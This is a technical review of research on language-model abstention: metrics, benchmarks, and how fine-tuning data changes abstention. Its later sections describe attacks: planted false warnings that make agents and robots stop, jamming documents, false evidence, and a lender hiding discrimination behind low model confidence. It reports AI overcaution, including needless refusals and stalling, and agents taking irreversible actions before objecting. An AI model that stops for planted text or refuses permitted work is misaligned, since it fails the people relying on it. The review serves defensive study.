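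Rewriting a small share of the fine-tuning data can change how often a model abstains. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for the fine-tuning examples with the most influence on abstention and rewrote the replies in 2.5% of the training set. In one of these examples, the question is whether two pieces of music are similar "or not something you know", and the original reply describes similarities in mood and theme. Replacing such replies with abstentions made four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters abstain on more unanswerable questions, while replacing them with definite answers made the models abstain on fewer. Rewriting randomly chosen examples had less effect.

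Luo and colleagues worded the new abstentions in many ways to keep the models from learning a single phrase. A model trained on varied wording can still learn to decline too readily. In some cases the effect also faded as training went on, so a developer who adds abstention examples early and then continues with ordinary training should test the finished model again.

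## Measuring whether a system abstains when it should

After setting a threshold or training a model to abstain, a developer has to check that the system abstains on the right questions. The test needs both answerable and unanswerable questions, because a system that never abstains can do well on answerable questions, and one that always abstains gets a perfect score on unanswerable ones.

### A high score from abstaining on almost everything

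*Meet, Compare, or Abstain* (Ren, Fan and colleagues, September 2026) describes LatWeave, a system for multi-hop questions. A language model extracts facts from documents into a structured store and later translates each question into conditions. An ordinary program then looks for entries that meet all the conditions. If it finds none, the system abstains, so it needs no confidence threshold.

LatWeave was tested for abstention on 130 questions from IIRC, a dataset whose question writers could not see the linked documents, so some questions have no answer. It abstained on 34 of the 35 unanswerable questions, but also on 93 of the 95 answerable ones. It answered the other three questions and got one right.

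Two standard measures describe the abstentions:

abstention recall = abstentions on unanswerable questions / all unanswerable questions = 34/35 = 0.97

abstention precision = abstentions on unanswerable questions / all abstentions = 34/127 = 0.27

LatWeave's recall looks excellent because recall ignores the answerable questions. Its precision is 0.27, the same as that of a program that abstained on all 130 questions (35/130), so on this dataset LatWeave's abstentions did not help identify which questions were answerable.

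The paper also uses its own "precision measure", on which LatWeave scores 0.944. This multiplies the share of unanswerable questions on which the system abstained by 1 minus the share it answered. Those two factors are equal, so the measure is abstention recall squared, and a system that always abstained would score 1. But Ren, Fan and colleagues report the result on answerable questions next to it and recommend reading the two together.

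A third measure, the over-abstention rate, should count only abstentions on questions that the system could have answered correctly. Researchers often count every abstention on an answerable question instead, which gives 98% for LatWeave. To find the true rate, a tester has to make the system answer the questions it abstained on and see how often it is right.

Ren, Fan and colleagues argue that abstaining was correct when the store lacked the necessary facts or the answer required arithmetic that LatWeave does not do. That is a fair description of safe behaviour, but by their own breakdown the store held the right answer for 39 of the 93 questions and LatWeave failed to find it. LatWeave did much better on 2WikiMultiHopQA, where it matched the reference answer on 86.5% of 1,258 questions.

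### The risk-coverage curve

Recall and precision describe a system at one setting. If the system gives a confidence score for each answer, a tester can try every threshold and plot selective risk against coverage. The area under this curve is the average selective risk over all levels of coverage, so a smaller area is better.

Two systems with the same area can suit very different purposes. Suppose each of two systems answers ten questions and gets three wrong:

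| System | Answers, from most to least confident | Area | Wrong among the top eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 wrong, 7 right, 2 wrong | 0.32 | 1 |
| B | 2 right, 2 wrong, 1 right, 1 wrong, 4 right | 0.32 | 3 |

A is the better choice for a developer who wants the system to answer most questions. A developer who can accept no errors can't use A, because its most confident answer is wrong, but could use B for the two answers it is most confident in.

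The area also mixes the quality of the confidence scores with the model's accuracy. A model that gets 4% of questions wrong and has random confidence scores has an area of about 0.04. A model that gets 30% wrong but ranks every error below every right answer has an area of about 0.05, although its confidence scores are far more useful.

Whitehead and colleagues also reported the highest coverage at fixed levels of risk, such as 1%. They picked the best threshold for each level using the test questions themselves. This is a fair way to compare confidence scores, but a developer who fixes the threshold in advance can expect somewhat worse results. These measures don't suit a model that only writes "I don't know" without giving a confidence, because it has a single pair of risk and coverage values instead of a curve.

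### Scores with a penalty for wrong answers

A developer who can quantify the harm of a mistake can use Chow's scoring directly, subtracting L points for each wrong answer. Whitehead and colleagues adapted this scoring to questions about photos, with penalties of 1, 10 and 100, and called it Effective Reliability. If a system abstains exactly when its answer would be wrong, its score equals its accuracy when it answers every question, whatever the penalty. A lower score means the system gave some wrong answers or withheld some right ones.

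Their version has a weakness on ambiguous photos. Ten people answered each question, and a model's answer gets partial credit of 0.3 points if it matches only one of theirs, but can lose 100 points if it matches none. If one annotator guessed at a blurred label and the model makes the same guess, it is not penalized.

Large penalties also dominate any average over several penalties. With L = 100, one mistake cancels a hundred right answers, so the average mostly reflects performance under the strictest penalty. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) avoids this with a scoring rule based on a confidence threshold τ, which is stated in the prompt. A right answer earns 1 − τ points and a wrong one loses τ, so at τ = 0.85 a right answer earns 0.15 and a wrong one loses 0.85. This is Chow's rule with L = τ/(1 − τ), about 5.7 here, divided by 1 + L so that no answer can earn or lose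 more than one point.

Systems that answer very different numbers of questions can still get similar penalty scores. On the IIRC questions with L = 1, LatWeave would score 1 − 2 = −1 point, almost the same as a system that abstained on everything. A model with 65 right answers and 65 wrong ones would score 0.

### The same questions under different penalties

A good system should abstain more often when mistakes cost more. To test this, Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025), in *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, gave models the same multiple-choice questions with different scoring rules stated in the prompt. The models date from 2024. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, three of them abstained at these rates:

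| Points for right and wrong answers | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and −1 | 7% | 42% | 6% |
| 1 and −8 | 6% | 22% | 5% |
| 1 and −4 | 4% | 16% | 4% |
| 1 and 0 | 1% | 2% | 2% |

Under the first rule, the models could only lose points by answering, yet they answered most of the questions. They could do the necessary reasoning in a simpler setting. When the task was to open one of four boxes, one of which held a prize, they declined 93% to 99% of the time under the same rule.

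A later version of *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* examined 100 samples of the models' reasoning from each task. The models calculated the expected score in 95 of the gambling samples but only 4 of the science samples. All four of those calculations were correct, so the models seem to have had the skill but rarely used it on the science questions.

Wu and colleagues therefore split the task into three separate calls: one to answer, one to state a confidence, and one to decide whether to release the answer. With 1 point for a right answer and −8 for a wrong one, this raised the average score of six models on GPQA from −3.5 to −1.3 points per question, still below the 0 they would have scored by abstaining on everything. When the stakes were low, the models did slightly worse with separate calls, because they declined questions on which even a random guess would have gained points on average.

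*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (January 2026) reports similar results. Abstention stayed low as the stated penalty rose, and the scores became strongly negative. Telling the models to use their own confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference. Applying a threshold to the stated confidence afterwards did improve the scores, according to the summary in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026). The stated confidence therefore contained useful information that the models' decisions did not reflect.

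The way a prompt offers abstention can matter more than the penalty. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* cites one experiment in which an instruction to abstain changed behaviour more than the size of the penalty did, and another in which adding an "Unknown" option to true-or-false questions inflated abstention. A tester who changes the penalty and the wording together cannot separate their effects. In *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025), the researchers therefore allowed "I don't know" in every version of their prompts for school mathematics problems, including the one with no penalty. The versions with a penalty also told the model to maximise its expected reward, so the cleanest comparison is among those versions.

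### Making a question unanswerable

A test also needs questions that the evidence does not settle. AbstentionBench created some by deleting everything except the final question from exam problems, but this makes the gap obvious. Removing a single fact is more realistic for systems that reason in steps.

For a multi-hop question, a tester can remove the paragraph that supports one of the steps. Sato and colleagues built partial contexts like this from MuSiQue and two other datasets. The question may still be answerable if another paragraph repeats the deleted fact, or the original context may already have been incomplete. In the study by Joren and colleagues, a model judged more than half of the unaltered MuSiQue contexts insufficient.

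Synthetic problems avoid both difficulties. Each problem in TreeCut, a 2025 set of arithmetic problems, is built from a tree of linked quantities. Removing a link on the path to the answer makes the problem provably unsolvable. Because the problems are newly generated, a model cannot have memorised the answers.

Majmudar and Filatova (2026), in *Load-Bearing Context*, wanted similar control over problems that people had written. They used 53 puzzles from the United Kingdom Linguistics Olympiad. Each puzzle gives a few phrases in an unfamiliar language with English translations, and the solver has to work out the rules and translate new phrases. Their Question Damage Score measures what happens when one example, j, is deleted:

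damage(j) = number of questions that need a word found only in example j

In a puzzle about Pali, an ancient Indian language, only the third example contains *hoti*, which means "is". Two questions need that word, so deleting the example gets a score of 2. In 46 of the 53 puzzles, deleting at least one of the examples removes information that a question needs. The other seven repeat enough information that any single example can be deleted without this happening.

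The researchers made two versions of each puzzle, one without a randomly chosen example and one without the example that had the highest damage score. They told three models to use only the examples and to write "N/A" for any question they could not answer:

| Model | Abstained on the 53 originals | Abstained on the 106 versions with a deletion | Abstained only after the deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
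| GPT-5.4 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3 | 6 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 30 | 21 |

Claude abstained on 30 versions with deletions, but on nine of those it had also abstained on the original puzzle, so those nine are not evidence that it noticed the deletion. The other 21 were split almost evenly between random deletions (10) and targeted ones (11), which suggests that Claude was not responding to the loss of needed information. However, the numbers are small, and a random deletion can also remove a needed word. The counts are also coarse, because they are for whole puzzles and a deletion usually damages only some of the questions.

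Some of the damaged puzzles may also have been solvable. A word that appears only once may contain a stem that appears elsewhere, and a clever solver could work out its meaning. When Majmudar and Filatova showed the models the original puzzles, the answers and the targeted deletions, the models classified between 13 and 23 of the 46 damaged puzzles as still solvable, so answering those puzzles may have been reasonable.

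Gemini also did at least as well as before on 21 versions that it had judged unsolvable. On a Cherokee puzzle, its score rose from 70% to 90%. It may have memorized published answers. Some of the gains could also be chance, since each version was run only once, and a tie would be unsurprising if the model got the damaged question wrong both times.

### Matched pairs and visible damage

The olympiad test works because it pairs each unanswerable puzzle with an intact, answerable version. If the answerable and unanswerable questions came from different sources, a model could score well by learning to abstain based on topic or writing style.

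Pairs are most informative when the tester scores both versions together. The system passes a pair only if it answers the intact version correctly and abstains on the damaged one. Suppose a test has 100 pairs of photos of shop signs, where half the pairs show handwritten signs and half show printed ones. In each pair, a poster hides the needed line in one photo. A system that abstains on every handwritten sign, answers every intact printed sign correctly and guesses at every damaged one would get 50% of the intact photos and 50% of the damaged photos right, but it would pass none of the pairs.

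Pairs can still contain artefacts, because the change that makes a question unanswerable can itself be a clue. If only the unanswerable photos contain a poster, a system could abstain whenever it sees one. A third photo, with the same poster over a blank part of the door, would reveal this. For text, the equivalent control is to delete a paragraph that isn't needed to answer the question. Questions that a language model has rewritten to make them unanswerable may also be longer or stranger than ordinary ones, so the control set should include answerable questions rewritten in the same way.

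### MM-AQA: damaged images and documents

MM-AQA applies these ideas to images. Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste (2026) introduced it in April in *Knowing When Not to Answer: Evaluating Abstention in Multimodal Reasoning Systems*. The paper by Abdaljalil and colleagues with the same main title is unrelated. MM-AQA's 2,079 items (1,137 answerable and 942 unanswerable) come from MMMU, which has university-level questions about images, and MMLongBench-Doc, which has questions about long documents.

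The researchers damaged the originals in 22 ways, which fall into eight groups. The table's last column gives the results for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which reasoned in steps and had a strongly worded instruction to reply "I Don't Know" if unsure.

| Source | Damage | Items | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU | Part of the image cropped or masked | 80 | 26.2% |
| MMMU | Image blurred, darkened or crossed with bars | 60 | 43.3% |
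| MMMU | Question changed to ask for something the image cannot show | 65 | 78.5% |
| MMMU | Question changed to be ambiguous or contradictory | 48 | 45.8% |
| Documents | Needed pages, figures or text hidden | 354 | 86.4% |
| Documents | Numbers or tables corrupted | 196 | 71.4% |
| Documents | False note added that contradicts the document | 85 | 37.6% |
| Documents | Question moved to a period the document does not cover | 54 | 64.8% |

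Madhusudhan and colleagues conclude that models abstain when evidence is clearly missing but try to work around evidence that is damaged but still present. That would make the pharmacy sign with one hidden line a hard case. But Claude may sometimes have answered masked MMMU questions from their wording alone, as other models did when Asadi and colleagues removed the images.

Some labels are debatable. When someone adds a false note to an intact document, a model may have good reason to trust the document, and the most helpful reply would point out the conflict. A filter also kept only items that vision-language models from the same family as the tested models had judged unanswerable, which could make the remaining items easier for the tested models. Human checkers did confirm 98% of a sample.

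### One model, with and without a verifier

The test covered GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen 2.5-32B-VL, all from 2025. Each model ran alone or with a verifier, a second call to the same model that included the question, the evidence and the proposed answer. The verifier's instructions described wrongly approving an answer as worse than abstaining.

The main scores sort replies into five categories. In the paper's text, a "false negative" is an abstention on an *unanswerable* item, but the formulas work only if it is an abstention on an *answerable* one. In plain words, they are

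accuracy on answerable items = right answers / (right answers + wrong answers + abstentions)

accuracy on unanswerable items = abstentions / (abstentions + answers)

On the MMMU part, Claude reasoning alone scored 68.0% on answerable items and 1.6% on unanswerable ones. With the verifier, it scored 37.0% and 88.1%. Together with the published abstention rates, these percentages give the counts:

| Reply | Claude alone | Claude with the verifier |
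|---|---|---|
| Answerable, right answer | 204 | 111 |
| Answerable, wrong answer | 96 | 34 |
| Answerable, abstained | 0 | 155 |
| Unanswerable, abstained | 4 | 223 |
| Unanswerable, answered | 249 | 30 |

Claude alone abstained four times, each time correctly, so its abstention precision is 100%, compared with 59% when it is used with the verifier. A developer who looked only at precision would choose Claude alone, even though it answered 249 unanswerable questions.

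The counts also help separate over-abstention from sensible caution. If Claude gave the same answers in both runs, then by abstaining on 155 answerable items it withheld 93 right answers and 62 wrong ones. Over-abstention would then be 93 out of 300, or 31%, instead of the 52% from counting every abstention.

Which system is right more often depends on the share u of questions that are unanswerable. The two are equal when

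0.680(1 − u) + 0.016u = 0.370(1 − u) + 0.881u

Collecting terms gives 0.310 = 1.175u, so u is about 0.26. In the test, 46% of the items were unanswerable, well above that level, so the verifier helped a lot. In a service where only 5% of questions are unanswerable, Claude alone would be right about 65% of the time and Claude with the verifier about 40%. The verifier's abstention precision would fall from 59% to about 8%, even if it behaved the same way on each kind of question.

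In that calculation, a wrong answer is no worse than a needless abstention. If wrong answers are penalized, the verifier is worthwhile with a smaller share of unanswerable questions. Even if every question were answerable, it would remove 62 wrong answers and 93 right ones, which is worthwhile when L is above 1.5.

The trade-off was much less severe for GPT-5. Adding the verifier lowered its score on answerable items from 64.1% to 59.1% and raised its score on unanswerable ones from 4.8% to 59.3%. The verifier therefore improved GPT-5's overall accuracy when more than about 8% of questions were unanswerable. Allowing up to three rounds of answering and checking did not help either Claude or GPT-5 overall. Qwen's overall score on the MMMU part fell to about chance with the verifier.

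For Claude, a better prompt achieved much of the same benefit without a second call. When Madhusudhan and colleagues told it to consider what evidence was present and missing before answering, it scored 64.3% and 62.8% on the MMMU part. The verifier does better than that only if more than about 52% of questions are unanswerable. On the documents, the same prompt had a larger downside, with scores of 46.4% and 82.8%.

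The researchers also tried a warning that wrong answers could have terrible consequences, including prison for the user. Without step-by-step instructions, this raised Claude's accuracy on unanswerable MMMU items from 1.2% to 41.7% and lowered its accuracy on answerable ones by only one point. They interpret this as a sign that the model normally suppresses its uncertainty. But the warning also included an instruction to say "I Don't Know" if unsure, which was not in the ordinary prompt, so part of the increase may have come from permission to abstain.

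### The human comparison

Madhusudhan and colleagues compare the models with an estimate of human expert performance. They use a version of the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect decisions and 0 for chance. The best system averages 0.34 across the two parts of the test, compared with an estimated 0.83 for the expert.

The researchers estimated a human expert's scores without having anyone take the test. They adjusted published human scores on MMMU to get 78.9% for answerable MMMU items, and assumed 90% for answerable document items and 98.5% for unanswerable items of both kinds. They also assumed that the expert never abstains on an answerable item, even though the expert gets some of them wrong.

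The 98.5% is optimistic, since people made errors on about 10.5% of the unanswerable questions in SQuAD 2.0, a well-known reading test. The researchers argue that the damage they introduced is easier to see. If people made errors at that rate on the unanswerable items in this test, the expert's score would fall to about 0.77. The models would still be far behind, but the size of the gap can only be estimated until people take the test.

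### Recognising an abstention

All these scores depend on a program or a person deciding which replies are abstentions. For MM-AQA, a program searched each reply for phrases from a list, such as "I don't know". This takes little computation and is easy to repeat, but it can miss a reply such as "a poster hides the Saturday line", which abstains without using any phrase on the list. It can also count "I don't know the brand, but the shop closes at eight" as an abstention, although that reply answers the question.

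Requiring an exact code such as "IDK" or "N/A" avoids most of these mistakes but also tests whether the model follows the format. Studies also differ in how they score missing replies. Majmudar and Filatova counted an empty output as an abstention, while *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* counts it as an error. A model that often runs out of tokens would therefore have a higher abstention rate under the first method and a higher error rate under the second.

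A language model used as a judge can recognise abstentions in more varied wording, but it also makes mistakes. The judge in AbstentionBench matched human labels on 88% of a sample. If such a judge misclassified 12% of answers and 12% of abstentions, a model that abstained on 2% of questions would appear to abstain on 13.5% of them. A fairly accurate judge can therefore be useless for measuring a rare behaviour. A tester should have people label a sample of answers and abstentions and report the judge's error rate for each.

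Scoring also needs more categories than "answered" and "abstained". Safety refusals and definite answers with a routine warning each need their own category. A reply that gives the pharmacy's weekday hours and explains that the Saturday line is hidden is a useful partial answer, so neither "answered" nor "abstained" describes it accurately.

### Checking whether the system named the failed step

A system can abstain on the right question for the wrong reason. If the pharmacy assistant replies that it cannot read the name over the door, that reply would pass as a correct abstention on any of the tests above. But the name is legible, and the photo doesn't show the Saturday line. The patient might take a clearer photo of the name without moving the poster.

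LatWeave's results show that a stated reason can be of little use to the user. The system found no matching entry for 21 of the 35 unanswerable questions (60%) and 71 of the 95 answerable ones (75%), so "no matching fact" was more common when an answer existed. It could mean that the documents lacked the fact, that the system had failed to extract it, or that the search had missed it, and each of these problems needs a different fix.

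When testers build a question by deleting information, they know what is missing and can check whether the system abstains for the right reason. For the Pali puzzle, a good reply would point out that no example shows how to say "is". For the question about Ashdown Pharmacy, it would name Clara Voss as the founder and say that the documents don't give her birthplace. A tester could count how many correct abstentions also identify the missing fact, and how often the system claims something is missing from the intact version. In MM-AQA, the verifier has to explain each abstention, but none of the scores measures whether the explanation is right.

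When the evidence supports none of the later steps, the system should name the first step that fails, because repairing a later one would not help. If the documents do not establish who founded the pharmacy, looking up Clara Voss's birthplace is pointless. Sato and colleagues used flip accuracy, which tests whether a model's inclination to answer changes when the missing fact is supplied, but not whether the model can identify that fact. Gu and colleagues came closer to testing this by having people check whether abstaining replies identified the missing condition. This check takes time, but a tester who records every deletion can give the annotators the correct reason to compare with each reply.

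## Attacks that exploit abstention

The tests in the previous section assume that nobody is tampering with the system. If a system stops when its evidence looks weak, an attacker can keep it from doing legitimate work by making the evidence look weak. An attacker can also make weak evidence look strong, so that the system answers when it should abstain. The organisation that runs the system can misuse abstention too, by turning people away and blaming the model's uncertainty.

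### False warnings for agents that act

Some agents use tools to send messages, edit files or book travel, so for them abstaining includes holding back an action. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 263 pairs of tasks for such agents. The tasks in each pair differ only in that one gives the agent a reason to stop, such as a missing detail, a broken tool or two conflicting records. To pass a pair, an agent has to carry out the sound task and either decline the other or ask for clarification. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the 17 models tested, passed 59.5% of the pairs, while choosing at random would pass at most 25%.

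For tasks that change something, the scoring also checks the log of tool calls, because some agents took an irreversible step and objected only afterwards. An agent might, for example, cancel a flight before noticing that the rebooking instructions contradict each other, leaving the traveller without a flight.

The reasons to stop in AgentAbstain are genuine. Xiao (2026), in *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface*, tested false reasons by adding an invented compliance notice to text the agent would read during a task. The official records stayed unchanged and showed no restriction, so the agent should have carried on, after a check if necessary. Of the 63 pairs Xiao tried to adapt, 51 were usable. In the other 12, the software discarded the added text before the agent could read it.

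An attack succeeded if the agent completed the clean task but failed the same task with the false notice. Xiao ran each agent with its ordinary prompt and with an extra prompt that urged caution:

| Model | Attack success, ordinary prompt | Attack success, cautious prompt | Clean tasks completed, ordinary and cautious |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 21.6% | 64.7% | 98%, 90% |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.5% | 41.2% | 88%, 71% |
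| Gemini 3 Flash | 9.8% | 86.3% | 96%, 96% |

The effect of the cautious prompt is clearest for Gemini, where the number of successful attacks rose from 5 to 44 out of 51. The prompt did not change Gemini's results on clean tasks, so a developer who tested only those would see no drawback. The effect on GPT-5.4 is harder to interpret, because it also completed about nine fewer clean tasks with the prompt and each task ran only once.

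The models were arguably not at fault, because the cautious prompt told them to stop at any sign of a warning, hold or restriction, and a false notice is such a sign. The mistake may have been writing a rule that any stranger's text can trigger. The figures for the ordinary prompt may also understate the danger, because the notice described its source as unverified and a real attacker would leave that out.

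The wording of a reason to stop may also affect whether an agent stops. Xiao described the same legal hold, a genuine reason to stop, either as an emphatic warning or as plain facts. On seven document tasks, DeepSeek always stopped for the warning and never for the plain facts. The other two models showed smaller differences in the same direction, but on publishing tasks the difference vanished for DeepSeek and reversed for Gemini. If the pattern is real, some agents will stop for an emphatic false warning but miss a genuine reason to stop when it is stated plainly.

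### Checking where a warning comes from

Xiao's defence labels each record with how far the agent can trust its source. The prompt then tells the agent to look for confirmation in official records, or in the content itself, before it stops. The table shows how many tasks with a false notice the agents completed under the ordinary prompt, the cautious prompt and the source check, in that order:

| Model | 15 document tasks | 16 publishing tasks |
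|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 80%, 27%, 100% | 69%, 19%, 75% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67%, 33%, 73% | 50%, 31%, 38% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100%, 13%, 100% | 81%, 38%, 75% |

In these tests, the source check mostly undid the damage that the cautious prompt had caused. It did much better than the cautious prompt, but compared with the ordinary prompt, it gained three document tasks for DeepSeek, one for GPT-5.4 and none for Gemini, and two of the three models did slightly worse on publishing tasks.

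An agent that discounts warnings might also ignore real risks. To test this, Xiao put genuinely confidential data into some documents. On seven publishing tasks, the source check reduced leaks for DeepSeek and Gemini compared with the ordinary prompt, but leaks for GPT-5.4 rose from two to three. Seven tasks are too few to show whether the check makes leaks more or less likely.

Forging the trust label had little effect on the document tasks, because the agents could look up the official record. When Xiao altered that record as well, the agents stopped on at least 93% of the tasks, which was correct given the altered record. The defence therefore helps only if official records are harder to alter than ordinary documents. Xiao also supplied accurate labels, but a real system would have to work out which sources to trust.

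### Robots that stall instead of stopping

Steinberg and Gal (2026), in *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-Controlled Robots*, found in April that a defence can replace one kind of disruption with another. In their simulation, a vision-language model chose a home robot's next action from an image of the room, the task and a transcript of nearby speech. They added short false warnings to the transcript. One defence was a prompt telling the model to treat all audio as unreliable. These are the results for the five most effective warnings:

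| Model | Full stops, no defence | Full stops with the defence | Any disruption with the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 71% | 5% | 5% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 70% | 2% | 27% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 45% | 30% | 34% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 84% | 10% | 98% |

The last column includes false alerts to people and replies that acknowledge the warning without continuing the task. Qwen acknowledged the warning in 88% of its trials, writing that it would ignore the audio and carry on, but it did this instead of taking the next useful action. The attack did not cause all of this disruption, since the same prompt disrupted Qwen in about two thirds of trials without any false warning, according to one calculation in the paper. Other passages give lower figures.

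The defence seems to have worked for Gemini, but with this prompt, all four models responded to fewer than 7% of genuine hazard reports. If a robot ignores all audio so that false shouts can't stop it, a person whose hand is in the way can't stop it by shouting either.

Two different warnings usually stopped the robots more often than the same warning repeated. For Qwen, the rates were 90% with different warnings and 46% with a repeated one. In their written reasoning, the models often treated different warnings as independent confirmation, although both came from the same attacker.

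Full stops were also less common when the operator's commands arrived as text and only background speech arrived as audio. Averaged over all warnings and prompts, the rate was 2% to 4%, compared with 5% to 14% when both arrived as audio. Steinberg and Gal recommend verifying speakers before their words reach the model and keeping safety stops outside it, but they did not test either measure.

### Planted documents that make a system decline

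A single document can also stop a search system from answering, an attack that Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov (2024) called jamming in *Machine Against the RAG*. A business might use it to keep bad reviews out of generated summaries. Declining to answer attracts less suspicion than a false answer because there is nothing to fact-check.

The tested systems normally retrieved five documents per question, so most of the evidence was still genuine. Even so, one planted document blocked between 28% and 73% of the questions that six small open models had previously answered. Documents made for one of these models had a success rate of at most 13% on larger or commercial models of the time. An attack aimed directly at GPT-4o blocked one of ten questions.

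Most of these documents read like gibberish, so a filter for improbable text separated them well from legitimate ones. Rewording the user's question before the search cut the attack's success rate to between 2% and 16%. But when there was no attack, rewording removed the answer to between 5% and 14% of questions and produced a new one for a similar share.

Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explicit Refusals*, planted fluent documents that led the system to discuss a question without settling it. Such a reply isn't abstention, because the system doesn't say that it has no answer, and the user may conclude that the sources disagree. More than 79% of these attacks worked, and fewer than 15% caused an open refusal. The filter for improbable text did not catch them. Most of the tests used small, older models.

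### When the evidence is false

A step checker tests whether a document supports a step, not whether the document is true, so a false document can mislead it. Suppose the available documents don't establish where Clara Voss, the founder of Ashdown Pharmacy, was born, so the system should abstain. Someone then plants a page stating that she was born in Graz, and an agent concludes from it that she was born in Austria. A checker like StepGap would probably pass this step because the page is about the right person and the sentence about Graz supports the sub-answer. A test for sufficient context would pass it too.

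Attackers can optimise planted passages for this kind of support. The method in *ToxicRAG* (2026) tests whether a model gives an answer from the planted passage alone. If a passage passes, a support checker is also likely to rate it as good evidence.

Honest documents that contradict the planted one don't reliably protect the system. Zhurekbay, Liu and Li (2026), in *DenialRAG*, studied an attack that uses a single document to openly dispute the right answer. Its success depended strongly on the model, and other attacks worked better against some models.

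Strict rules for handling conflicting documents can also help an attacker. In the system by Abdaljalil and colleagues, one strong contradiction outweighs any amount of support, so a planted sentence could turn a correct "yes" into a false "no". If the system instead abstained whenever documents disagreed, the same sentence would stop it from answering. When one genuine page and one planted page disagree, a rule that treats all sources alike gives the system no basis for choosing the genuine one.

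The system therefore needs information about the sources, or it has to discard suspicious documents. Jung, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found in *CamoDocs* that defences which remove many documents, such as TrustRAG, can reduce successful attacks, but they also made the systems much less useful on questions that depend on retrieved documents. Requiring two independent sources has a similar drawback, because it would block the page about Graz but also every true answer that only one document contains.

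A confidence threshold may not help either. If the planted page turns up in every search, repeated runs will agree on the false answer. The guarantees for calibrated thresholds also assume that nobody has changed the inputs.

### Low confidence as an excuse

*Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) describes a lender that wants to turn away certain applicants without openly rejecting them. The lender trains its model to be less confident about this group, then sends the "uncertain" cases to a slow review or demands more paperwork. The predictions stay accurate, so an auditor who checks only accuracy finds nothing wrong. The researchers call the attack Mirage, but it is unrelated to the mirages that vision-language models produce.

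One experiment with loan data targeted people under 35 with low credit scores who wanted to borrow for home improvements, about 2% of all cases. Training pushed the model's confidence for this group towards 0.6, although its predictions for them were still right 93.7% of the time, compared with 93.6% before. A lender that abstains when confidence is below 0.8 could therefore decline to decide on most of these applicants.

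The gap between confidence and accuracy exposes the manipulation. An auditor runs the model on reference cases with known outcomes, sorts them into bins by confidence, and calculates for each bin

gap = |share of right predictions − average confidence|

Averaging the gaps between confidence and accuracy over all cases can hide a large gap in a small group. Suppose, with invented figures, that 60 of 1,000 reference cases have a confidence of 0.6. Twenty are from the targeted group, and 94% of those are right. The other 40 are genuinely uncertain, and 60% of those are right. About 71% of the 60 cases are right, so the gap in this bin is 0.11. But the bin holds only 6% of all cases, so it adds only 0.007 to the average. Confidential Guardian therefore compares every bin with a fixed limit. In the loan experiment, the gap in the targeted bin was also 0.11, while the average rose from 0.009 to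 0.029. If the auditor already suspects a particular group, it makes sense to test that group separately, which would show a gap of 0.34 in the invented example.

The lender might report false confidence scores to the auditor. To prevent this, Confidential Guardian uses a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that lets the lender prove that the scores come from a fixed model without revealing the model. The proof took 0.42 seconds per case for the loan model, or seven minutes for 1,000 cases. For a larger model that judged people's ages from photos, it took an estimated 333 seconds per case, or almost four days for 1,000 cases.

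The audit works only if the reference cases include enough people from the targeted group. As the researchers removed more of these cases, the manipulation became harder to detect. A failed audit also doesn't prove intent, because a model nobody has tampered with can be badly calibrated.

Passing the audit also doesn't prove that the lender is fair. The lender could set a higher threshold for one group, or collect so little information about its members that the model's low confidence is justified. Neither would show up as miscalibration. The audit also requires confidence scores, which a system that only writes "I don't know" doesn't provide. In that case, an auditor could compare how often the system abstains on matched questions from different groups.

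### What theory says about inserted questions

Edelman and Goel (2026), in *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections*, study a learner that receives questions one at a time. Some come from an ordinary source and an adversary inserts others, but nobody tells the learner which are which. The learner answers each question or abstains, then sees the right answer. The total error counts every wrong answer, plus abstentions on ordinary questions but not on inserted ones.

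Earlier work shows that if the learner knows what ordinary questions look like, its total error need only grow with the logarithm of the number of questions. T. Edelman and Goel proved in February 2026 that without this knowledge, an attacker can force the total up to the order of the square root of the number of questions, even in a very simple learning problem. For a million questions, the natural logarithm is about 14 and the square root is 1,000, though both results leave out constant factors.

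In the proof, the adversary divides the questions into about √T blocks and picks one at random to contain the ordinary questions. The learner cannot tell from the questions which block it is. If the learner abstains, the abstention counts as an error if the question was ordinary, which has a probability of about 1/√T. If it answers, its chance of being wrong is of the same order. Over T questions, the expected number of errors is therefore of the order of T × 1/√T = √T.

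The average error per question can still fall towards zero as T grows, so abstention remains useful under attack. The result suggests that developers should keep a record of ordinary inputs from before outsiders could tamper with them. But the theory assumes that the answers the learner sees afterwards are always true, so it covers an adversary who picks awkward questions but not one who plants false documents.

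### Whether to check, stop or carry on

An agent that reads a warning can carry on, stop, or check the source first. Suppose that ignoring a genuine warning has a loss of 1, stopping needlessly has a loss of 0.2, and checking costs 0.02. Let q be the probability that the warning is genuine. If the check is always right, the expected losses are

carry on: q

stop: 0.2 × (1 − q)

check: 0.02

Checking is best when q is between 0.02 and 0.9. If the check wrongly dismisses one in ten genuine warnings, the expected loss from checking rises by 0.1q, and stopping becomes better when q is above 0.6. If a check adds a loss of 0.2, perhaps because a person has to make several phone calls, it is never better than stopping.

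An attacker can change q by sending many false warnings. Once fewer than 2% are genuine, ignoring them all gives the lowest average loss, and a real warning is then likely to go unnoticed. Steinberg and Gal likewise expect human operators to learn to ignore a robot that keeps raising false alarms. Checks also use up resources, so an attacker can do damage even if every check gives the right result. With these figures, ten checks add as much loss as one needless stop.

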